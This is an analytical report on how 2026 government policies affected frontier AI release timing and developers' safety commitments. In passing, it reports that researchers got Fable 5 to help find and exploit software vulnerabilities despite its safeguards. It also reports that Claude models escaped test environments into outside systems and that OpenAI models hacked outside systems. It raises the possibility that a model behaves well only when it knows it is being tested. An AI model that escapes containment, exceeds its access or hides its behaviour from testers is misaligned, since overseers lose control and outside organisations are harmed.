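On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners that defend computer systems. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was withdrawing both models for everyone to make sure it complied. It later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

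The department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to keep these capabilities from foreign attackers. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the problem, but it also reports that government testers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

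Developers had little reason to expect such an order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated remote access to a model as an export, and its published advice since 2009 had suggested that such access was not one. It had also never controlled a model itself, as distinct from the model's weights or source code.

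On 26 June, the department let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted all the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often.

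### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but initially offered it only to about 20 government-approved organisations. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, two White House offices had raised security concerns, and officials approved customers case by case. OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request. It objected to making this the default, saying that the restriction kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

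*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July. The 13-day wait may overstate the effect of the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by people before the launch. Without the request, OpenAI might have done that testing after a public release, or it might have waited anyway.

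These delays were substantial compared with the usual time between releases. Fable 5 was unavailable for about two thirds as long as Anthropic's average gap between models in early 2026, and GPT-5.6 was delayed for over a third as long as OpenAI's average gap. Both companies used the time to improve or test safeguards against people misusing the models for cyberattacks, but this work gives little protection against a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

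Officials finished designing the voluntary process in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that the process covers only closed models for now. A developer can therefore avoid review by publishing a model's weights, even though it can never withdraw them. Gao also quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who thinks companies cannot really refuse a review if the White House sees a threat to national security.

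A regular 30-day review would delay each model without necessarily making releases less frequent. If a developer finishes a model every month and each one waits a month, the public still gets a new model every month.

### Z.ai's response

Foreign developers quickly used the withdrawal of Fable 5 to promote their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised "borderless" access to a model that any company could download. Epoch AI dates the release three days later. Sakana, a leading Japanese lab, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

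Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the American order could have changed only the launch date and the marketing. GLM-5.2 was also a weaker substitute for Fable 5. It scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 162 for Fable 5, and American labs had passed 152 by November 2025.

Some customers may still prefer a weaker model that no foreign government can switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser think companies around the world learned from the order that relying on American AI is risky. They offer no evidence that many customers left during the 19 days. But if officials expect customers to switch to China whenever an American model is held back, they may be less willing to hold one back again.

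### China's review before release

China has required pre-launch reviews of AI for longer than the United States has. Every AI service for the public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2025, companies had completed this process for more than 700 generative AI models, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Products must display their filing numbers, and the regulator can fine or suspend companies that break the rules.

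The assessment mainly covers a model's outputs and training data. TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, lists 31 risks for companies to check. They include discrimination, violations of privacy or copyright, and content that opposes the socialist system, but not loss of human control. The assessment can therefore delay a chatbot over a political answer without testing for the dangers that most concern researchers who study AI races.

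Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the filing system as evidence that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry. Release dates in Epoch AI's list are consistent with this: the gaps between releases of Moonshot AI's main models in 2026 shrank from 83 days to 53 and then 34. However, the number of filings does not show how long each model waited, and a lab can publish weights or sell access abroad before it offers a service in China. The system probably delays some launches, but by an unknown amount.

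### DeepSeek's missing model

China's push for domestic chips may have delayed DeepSeek's R2 model. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model. DeepSeek tried to train R2, R1's successor, on them but ran into persistent technical problems. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. One of the newspaper's sources said these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May.

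The account depends on anonymous sources, and other explanations are possible. The Information reported in June 2025 that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance. American export controls limited the supply of Nvidia chips, so training on Nvidia's chips from the start might not have been easy either.

Epoch AI's list includes no model called R2. DeepSeek released several smaller updates in 2025 but did not release V4-Pro until 24 April 2026, 15 months after R1. R1 was about 3 points below the best American model on Epoch AI's index, and V4-Pro was more than 12 points below. At the recent rate of progress, this means DeepSeek went from two or three months behind to almost 11.

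Moonshot faced the same American controls, but four days before V4-Pro came out, it had a model that scored slightly higher. This makes it more likely that a problem specific to DeepSeek caused the delay, and the failed training on Huawei chips could be that problem. If the reports are right, a policy meant to strengthen China's AI industry slowed one of its best developers. The delay did not come from concern about safety, and there is no sign that DeepSeek used the extra time for safety work.

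### Later releases and slower development

A developer that holds back a model's release can still use the model internally. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared Anthropic's internal models with its public ones from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 after allowing for the withdrawal of Fable 5. Brinton proposes that labs should use only publicly released models for their AI research. Under this rule, delaying a release would also slow development.

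The June directive may have done so briefly, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the new models. Up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American labs were born abroad, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, though many of them may have become citizens. For two weeks, some of Anthropic's researchers had to work without its best models. OpenAI's staff faced no such restriction on GPT-5.6.

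Developers can also slow down for their own reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, cited a security incident and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Government policy is therefore not the cause of every later delay.

The best-documented effect of national policy on release dates is delay. Official documents and the developers' statements confirm that the US government kept Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from the public for two to three weeks over security concerns. Policy plausibly delayed DeepSeek's R2 too, but this is less certain because the accounts of it are anonymous. National competition may also have made American labs release models sooner, but commercial rivalry explains the known cases at least as well.

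## Have national policies changed how much developers spend on safety?

Developers publish very little about what they spend on safety. Most of the public evidence is about what they promise to do, and several leading labs have weakened their promises since 2025. Anthropic says national politics was part of the reason for weakening its own.

### What would have to be measured

An outsider would need to know both how much of a developer's money, staff, compute and testing time goes to safety and what share of the total that is, because the two can move in opposite directions. For example, if a lab doubles its budget from $10 billion to $20 billion and raises safety spending from $500 million to $800 million, it spends 60 percent more on safety, but safety's share of the budget falls from 5 to 4 percent.

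Whether this lab has become more careful or more dangerous depends on how hard a more capable model is to secure. Suppose all the money goes to compute and the lab began with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. Under the formulas of Jensen and colleagues, with α and β at 0.5, that chance falls to about 85 percent if the tradeoff is steep (θ = 2) and rises to about 90.5 percent if it is mild (θ = 0.5).

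Even basic figures are missing. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many of their technical employees worked mainly on safety research, as part of a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices. Five companies returned the survey. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", and that was for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but did not say how large they were.

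Stock market listings will reveal more about the labs' finances, though not necessarily about safety. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI. But American accounting rules require a company to report only its total research and development spending, not the share that went to safety. The boundary between safety and other research is also unclear, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

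Labs have also become more secretive. The average score on an index of how much AI companies disclose rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Compute was one of the areas where companies disclosed the least.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after both of the team's leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never delivered the promised amount.

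The pledge was also smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it grows 256-fold in four years, and a fifth of the original amount would then be less than 0.1 percent of the total.

OpenAI made and abandoned its promise of compute for safety research while President Biden was in office, before the Trump administration adopted its AI Action Plan. A lab can therefore cut back on safety compute even without a change of government.

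More recently, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion for curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. It said in March 2026 that it would invest at least $1 billion within a year. The resilience work includes independent testing and safety research, but the foundation has not said how it will divide the money, and grants to outsiders do not show what OpenAI itself spends on safety.

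### What the safety grades can tell

The AI Safety Index uses grades in place of the missing spending figures. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, based on 37 indicators such as testing for dangerous abilities and whistleblower protection.

| Company | Home | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Published its own safety framework |
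|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

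The grades of two American and two Chinese companies fell in about half a year, and only Meta's rose. Part of the fall may come from changes in the assessment. This edition added indicators for military use and serious incidents, one expert joined the panel, and for the first time xAI did not return the survey.

The American companies average about 1.8 and the Chinese ones about 0.7, a gap of roughly one point. But Anthropic and xAI, which work under the same federal government, are two points apart. Differences between companies therefore matter at least as much as differences between countries. Mistral came last even though the EU has some of the strictest AI rules.

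The grades are a poor measure of spending. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little, and that it has to take official reports as true. The institute has also long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need.

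### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Developers' safety frameworks describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. Unlike budgets, these frameworks show how willing a developer is to delay. Since 2025, some frameworks have made that willingness depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards to account for the risk that another developer's models already create. OpenAI may do so only if the change does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, the company publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than that developer's.

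Anthropic's current policy has a similar provision. To justify going ahead with a model, the company may compare the model's risks and safeguards with those of competitors. If this comparison plays a major role in the justification, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous advice about chemistry, refusing to give it protects few people and annoys legitimate users. However, if ten labs each add one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, each can compare itself with the other nine and call its own contribution small. The index's experts warned that these conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

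The conditions could also allow one country's industrial policy to affect safety in another. China encourages open-weight releases. If a Chinese lab published a highly capable model with few safeguards, American labs could cite it as a reason to relax their own, even without pressure from their government to move faster. OpenAI's conditions would still require it to be more careful than the Chinese lab.

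### The retreat from promises to pause

Pledges to pause have weakened too. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The commitment applied regardless of what other labs did.

Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The company now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other developers do separately from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It has promised to follow the stricter ones if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

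The index's experts also found that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. xAI's framework allows the expected benefits of a release to outweigh a risk found in testing and does not name anyone responsible for the decision.

In Gan's terms, a lab that keeps an unconditional promise to pause ignores the racing hurdle whenever a model crosses its danger threshold, but a lab whose promise depends on its rivals goes back to weighing what it would lose to them. The second lab's safety budget could stay the same or even grow while the lab became less willing to wait.

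Anthropic kept its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also added duties, including a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own procedures. These require staff and time, so the new policy may well cost more to run than the old one. But it no longer contains the unconditional promise that could have caused Anthropic to fall behind in the race.

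### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to a combination of three problems, including "an anti-regulatory political climate". It wrote that policy had shifted "toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", while discussion of safety had made little progress at the federal level. This is unusually direct evidence of a link between national policy and a developer's safety commitments, because it comes from the developer itself.

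The other two problems would have existed under any government. One was that Anthropic could not tell clearly whether its models had crossed some of the policy's danger thresholds. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The other problem was that a company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest level of protection against theft of a model "currently not possible" and expects it to require help from national security agencies.

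Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments to impose similar safeguards on all developers, so its complaint about politics is mainly that governments adopted no common rule. It did not attribute the change to subsidies or export controls. A company that drops a popular promise has reason to emphasise outside causes, although rivals' behaviour would have given Anthropic a motive to drop this one even in a different political climate.

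Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It mentions "other frontier AI developers" without naming a company or a country. It adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so Anthropic changed its promise in anticipation of a race it might lose.

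An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The executive's remark did not specify whether those competitors were American or Chinese. Anthropic's closest competitors were American, so this reason would probably have applied even without countries competing with each other.

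Anthropic published the new policy on 24 February 2026, the same day that Secretary Hegseth met with the company and gave it three days to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic could hardly have rewritten the policy in response to that meeting, and its announcement does not mention the dispute. But Hegseth's department had been pressing the company since the previous autumn, and that earlier pressure may have had some influence.

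### Laws that brought more safety paperwork

Other government policies have pushed developers to strengthen at least their written safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework whose main threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, closely follows California's SB 53.

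Some of the new wording concerns resources. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to provide appropriate human, financial and computational resources to the people responsible for managing risk. In its 2026 framework, Meta promises its director of alignment and risk sufficient resources of the same three kinds. Neither document gives an amount, so Meta could keep the promise without spending more than before.

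These rules are not part of efforts to promote national AI industries, and the Trump administration has tried to remove some state laws, citing competitiveness. If it succeeded, industrial policy could reduce safety work by removing a legal duty, even if the reward for winning the race stayed the same. The size of the reduction would depend on how much of the work companies continued voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks before any of these laws required one.

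### Public money for safety and for promotion

Governments also pay for some safety work themselves. In 2023, Britain gave an initial £100 million (about $125 million at the time) to the body that became the AI Security Institute. In 2024, the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test advanced models and study their risks.

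Governments spend far more on promoting the industry than on safety. The US government's $8.9 billion stake in Intel was 890 times as large as that first $10 million, though the government can sell the shares and Intel makes chips for many purposes. The EU plans to contribute about €10 billion to its gigafactories. Even Britain's £100 million equals only about 80 minutes of investment by the four largest American spenders at their rate in the third quarter of 2026.

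The comparison exaggerates the imbalance in some respects. Testing a model costs far less than training one, so an extra $10 million could do much more for testing than for the supply of compute. Scott Alexander estimates that this amount would pay for METR's work for two years. Safety work also takes place outside the two institutes, for example at the National Security Agency.

More public testing might not increase the total amount of safety work, because a developer might do less of its own if it expected government experts to catch its mistakes. But a public finding that a model was dangerous could force the developer to spend money on a fix, as Anthropic did when it trained a new filter for Fable 5 while the model was withdrawn.

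### Why simple comparisons mislead

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a subsidy, an export control or a change in official language on any lab's safety spending. Comparing spending before and after President Trump's return to office wouldn't isolate it either, because too much else changed.

Commercial rivalry intensified. OpenAI, for example, declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Labs also took on large financial obligations. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to use its compute to serve paying customers, whatever government policy is. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which may reflect what its lawyers thought investors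 wanted to read.

Other changes gave labs reasons to spend more on safety. Models that could find and exploit software flaws needed stronger safeguards than earlier chatbots. More families sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they blamed on chatbots, which raised the expected cost of an unsafe product. A lab's safety budget could therefore have grown during these years even if national policy made it smaller than it would otherwise have been. Safety's share of the budget might also have fallen only because the lab was buying more chips to meet demand.

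Comparing countries does not isolate the effect of industrial policy on safety. Chinese labs get lower safety grades, but they also have less compute, publish more of their models' weights and face different disclosure rules, all of which could also affect their grades.

### A comparison that could work

A better test would compare safety spending at developers that received public support with spending at similar developers that did not, before and after the award. Programmes that score their applicants are well suited to this test, because a developer that just qualified for free computing time probably differs little from one that narrowly missed qualifying, apart from the award.

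Suppose funded and unfunded developers both start with 5 percent of their technical staff on safety. Two years later, the share is 6 percent among the funded developers and 8 percent among the unfunded ones. This comparison suggests that the programme reduced the share by two percentage points, because the funded developers would probably have reached 8 percent without the award. Looking only at the funded group would instead suggest that the programme increased safety work.

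Competition complicates this test because, in Jensen and colleagues' model, a subsidy for one developer also changes how much its rival spends on safety. If the award led both funded and unfunded developers to cut safety staff from 5 to 4 percent of their workforce, the difference between them would be zero and the programme would appear harmless. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing whole markets, such as medical AI in countries that funded a developer and in countries that did not.

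Researchers would also learn more about smaller companies than about frontier developers, because there are too few frontier labs for a reliable statistical comparison and most public computing programmes serve start-ups and universities. Even for smaller companies, researchers would need safety figures from before the award, which a government could collect on the application form.

The effect of talk about a foreign rival would be easier to isolate, because researchers could randomly choose who hears it. Hill and Stein similarly asked structural biologists to imagine projects with and without a competitor. In a survey, researchers could ask AI engineers to plan the testing of a new model, telling some that their nearest rival was American and others that it was Chinese. If the second group planned less testing, the rival's nationality would probably be the cause. However, the survey would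 measure only intentions, and engineers at a real lab might not decide when to release a model.

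## Can public money and rules be designed to reward safety?

A government can make accidents more expensive, make safety work cheaper, or reserve its support for developers that meet a safety standard. These policies differ in who pays for the extra safety, how they affect AI adoption, and whether a developer still gains by hurrying.

### Fines, audits and subsidies

Customers already pay developers for some safety, but in Tsoy's model the developer gets only part of the benefit because it bargains over its fees. Suppose extra safety training for a chatbot costs $180 and raises the profits of the three travel agencies that use it by $100 each. The training would leave the agencies and the developer $120 better off in total. But if the developer can capture only half of the $300 gain, it receives $150, which is less than the training costs, so it doesn't do the training.

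A government can strengthen the incentive by fining companies for accidents or by paying for part of the training. The table compares the two policies in a simple version of the model, in which doubling safety training halves accidents. The agencies do the training themselves and choose the amount that minimizes their total cost. Each figure is scaled so that its value without the policy is 100.

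| Policy | Safety training | Accidents | Agencies' accident costs | Agencies' training costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines double the cost of each accident | 141 | 71 | 141 | 141 |
| Government pays half the cost of training | 141 | 71 | 71 | 71 |

Both policies prevent the same number of accidents, but fines make the chatbot more expensive to use, which could slow the adoption of AI. The subsidy makes the chatbot cheaper and could speed up adoption, but the government has to spend as much on training as the agencies do.

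Audits can enforce a minimum level of safety even without a subsidy. Their effect depends on whom the government audits. Suppose the agencies' chatbots receive 100 units of safety training, 30 from the developer and 70 from the agencies. If auditors require the developer to provide 60, the agencies cut their contribution to 40 and the total stays the same. The requirement increases the total only if it exceeds 100. A minimum for the finished chatbots also has no effect unless it exceeds the 100 units they already receive. If either requirement is too strict, agencies may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market.

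Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce these rules perfectly. The model also leaves out catastrophes. Fines would work less well against them because a company cannot pay for damage worth more than everything it owns.

### Penalties and rewards in a race

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares penalties that slow down unsafe developers with rewards that speed up safe ones in simulated technology races. Penalties could improve safety but also suppress useful innovation, which the researchers call over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewards led developers to choose safety without this drawback.

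A simplified model of a race shows when over-regulation can occur. Suppose a reckless team, which skips safety precautions, works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below one third, two reckless teams achieve more on average than two careful ones because their extra speed makes up for the failures, so a penalty that slowed them would reduce what they achieve. A penalty is most useful when the chance is between one third and about 78 percent. Both teams would then do better if both were careful, but recklessness can still spread because a reckless team beats a careful one to the prize.

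The one-third threshold is based only on the teams' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harms the public, a penalty is justified at a much lower risk. Rewards may add to the danger when it comes partly from speed, because a careful developer that receives extra resources may reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and its rivals may hurry to keep up.

### Money that comes with safety conditions

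A government can require developers to agree to safety terms before it gives them compute or money, but the terms have to cover more than the grant itself. Suppose a developer uses 90 units of compute for performance and 10 for safety, and has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. The government then gives it 10 more units. The table applies the formulas of Jensen and colleagues, with the steep tradeoff from earlier examples (θ = 2).

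| What the developer does with the grant | Compute for performance | Compute for safety | Chance of avoiding a disaster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides it in the same proportions as before | 99 | 11 | 89.6 |
| Adds all of it to safety | 90 | 20 | 92.7 |
| Uses it for safety but moves its own 10 units to performance | 100 | 10 | 89.0 |

In the last case, the developer spends the whole grant on safety but is less safe than it was without the grant. A condition on spending therefore needs to stop the developer from cutting its own safety spending. The government could instead require the developer's model to pass an independent test, but this would reward safety only to the extent that the test measures it.

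Few existing programmes attach safety conditions to public support. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for large AI data centres. Companies that built there would have had to arrange assessments of the national-security risks of models developed on the sites. President Trump revoked the order that July.

Government purchasing also has some safety conditions. Under White House guidance from April 2025, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it and stop using systems that do not meet minimum standards. These rules give suppliers a reason to make products reliable for government work, but do not cover how suppliers train their most capable models.

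OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation goes further. It includes evaluations of severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would make government contracts depend on meeting requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the duties the blueprint lists have to be met in sequence, and that the most important ones depend on earlier steps it does not spell out. For example, a government cannot buy only from developers that pass an audit until someone has decided what auditors should check.

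Some conditions on federal money discourage safety rules. According to LexBlog's *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance* (2025), the AI Action Plan of July 2025 suggested withholding federal funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulation but did not define the term. Secretary Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause for defence contracts works similarly.

Even a well-designed grant may be too small to influence a leading lab. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In Gan's baseline, a racing lab that waits a month loses 2.75 percent of what it expects to own, before counting any reduction in danger. For a lab worth $1.4 trillion, that is about $38 billion. The lab would refuse any grant below that amount if it thought the safety condition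 would delay it by a month without reducing danger.

Faster permits would cost the government less. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate for a 100-megawatt data centre implies that opening a gigawatt of American capacity a year sooner would be worth about $5.4 billion to its owner. That would pay for a lot of testing, but probably not for a long delay.

### What Operation Warp Speed did

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, separated the decision to fund a product from the decision to approve it. From May 2020, the government supported six vaccine candidates and paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which would work. Companies could therefore prepare factories while their trials were still running, and taxpayers bore much of the loss if a vaccine failed.

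The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still decided which vaccines Americans could use. In October 2020, it asked companies for safety data covering a median of at least two months after participants' final dose. This effectively ruled out authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November, although Trump had said this was possible. The FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December.

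The Pfizer contract rewarded safety directly by promising $1.95 billion for 100 million doses only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the companies delivered it. Government support did not guarantee approval. The government promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion, but the FDA never authorised its vaccine. The government also bought from several companies, so a company that finished second could still make a large sale. In Gan's terms, this limited the share of the reward that went only to the winner.

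An AI programme could copy these contracts, but it would lack a regulator like the FDA. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before release, and the review process that the White House created in June 2026 is voluntary. The FDA could also compare vaccinated people with people given a placebo. No similar trial can establish whether a model will pursue harmful goals after release, since it might behave well only because it recognises it is being tested.

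AI can also cause harm before anyone decides whether to approve it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Safety conditions for AI would have to cover training and testing as well as release, because a model, unlike a vaccine awaiting approval, can reach outsiders without anyone releasing it.

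### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, does cover training. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into other systems.
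2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer addresses the problem that executives can ignore internal safety teams. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly would be harder to bypass.

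However, the accord has no penalties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings. A company that broke its promise would mainly risk its reputation, and only if someone found out. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that some of the measures repeated things the companies were already doing or had promised. The accord may therefore have changed behaviour less than its list of duties suggests.

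Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies understood that they had to police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he also argued that outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models, and that agencies such as the FBI would catch people who misused them. Earlier that day, he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology and said the United States was "leading by a lot". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he was considering a ten-person board to oversee the safety of AI tools.

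The voluntary accord does have practical advantages. It did not need approval from a divided Congress, and companies can update their methods faster than legislators can update a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. The text also allows the four layers to become law later. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, thought the accord left questions open. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" but not a complete answer.

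Trump's other arguments are weaker. The models' complexity is a reason to employ expert auditors, and the accord already relies on outside auditors. The FBI can investigate a person who misuses a model, but an arrest does not stop a model from acting dangerously on its own. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

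The signatories disagreed about how much remained to be done. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said innovation and safety did not conflict. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and Amodei said ways to address the risks were still under discussion.

### If every lab spent more on safety

Suppose the accord led every lab to devote a larger share of its compute to safety. Gan's model can estimate how much this would help if the labs could still choose their own speed. The table compares racing labs with labs under a common rule on the pace of research.

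| Compute for safety (%) | Racing labs' compute for capability research (%) | Racing labs' compute left for customers (%) | Chance of catastrophe in the race (%) | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 75.0 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 58.9 | 31.1 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 75 | 0 | 53.6 | 4.1 |

In Gan's model, requiring labs to spend 25 percent on safety reduces the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, even though the labs respond by racing faster. The model's formulas imply that the chance would have fallen further, to about 46 percent, if the labs had kept capability research at 50 percent. The faster race therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

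Labs speed up because the extra safety work makes doing so less dangerous. At the old pace, another month of delay now removes less hazard but reduces a lab's chance of winning the prize by just as much. Labs also speed up if audits make safety research more productive without increasing its share of compute. A 25 percent improvement in productivity would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent.

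The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up in response to the 25 percent requirement. Labs in the model gain nothing from serving customers during the race, so they can move all the compute used for customers into research. Real labs need the revenue to pay for their chips. On the other hand, the model assumes that labs do the required safety work, while a real lab might relabel ordinary product improvements as safety research.

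Making the accord's four layers legally binding would give labs a stronger reason to carry them out. But as Gan notes, each lab could still choose its own speed.

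## Can developers slow down together while their governments want to win?

In theory, competing developers can slow down together without a law if the danger threatens their own profits enough and each can see what the others are doing. Governments affect both conditions. In the second half of 2026, the leaders of several American labs proposed slowing down. Their proposals ran into antitrust law, suspicion of their motives and the US government's wish to stay ahead of China.

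### When two rivals can agree to wait

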